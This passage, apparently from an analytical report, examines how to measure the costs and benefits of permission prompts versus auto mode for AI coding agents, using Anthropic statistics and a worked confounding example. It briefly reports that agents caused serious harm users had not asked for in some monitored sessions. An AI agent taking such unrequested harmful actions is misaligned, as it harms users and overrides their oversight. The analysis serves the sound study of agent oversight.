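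None of Anthropic's three posts on permission prompts and their replacements reports how long users take to answer. Total running time is a poor substitute because agents wait for other things too. Jellyfish Research analysed its customers' Claude Code records for *AI Agent Autonomy* and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. An operator can measure how much of the delay comes from the gate only by logging when each request was sent and answered.

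### Whether the work succeeded

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. This doesn't establish that auto mode leads to more successful work, because the most active users may have been more likely to adopt it and a pull request may be wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could have caused both changes.

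Comparisons of safety have similar problems. Anthropic examined sessions that its monitoring system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages don't show how often each mode causes harm, since they leave out how many sessions the system flagged. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

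Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured success in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript, and a "verified" success also required hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. This method isn't an external oracle as defined earlier, because the agent may have written the tests itself. The verified success rate was 15% for users who seemed to be novices at the task and 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate expertise.

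That difference could easily distort a comparison of sessions with and without a gate. Suppose novices succeed 15% of the time and experts 30%, whether or not there is a gate. If experts run 80% of the ungated sessions and 40% of the gated ones (invented shares), the success rate will be 27% without the gate and 21% with it, so the gate would appear to lower the success rate by 6 percentage points although it has no effect.

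Sessions that bypass permission checks resemble the open arm, but users choose both the mode and the task, so records of these sessions can't be used to determine the governance cost. An operator could measure it by copying low-risk tasks into isolated environments and running each one with manual approval, with automatic approval and without a gate. If real reviewers aren't available, the evaluator can sample waiting times from the operator's logs.
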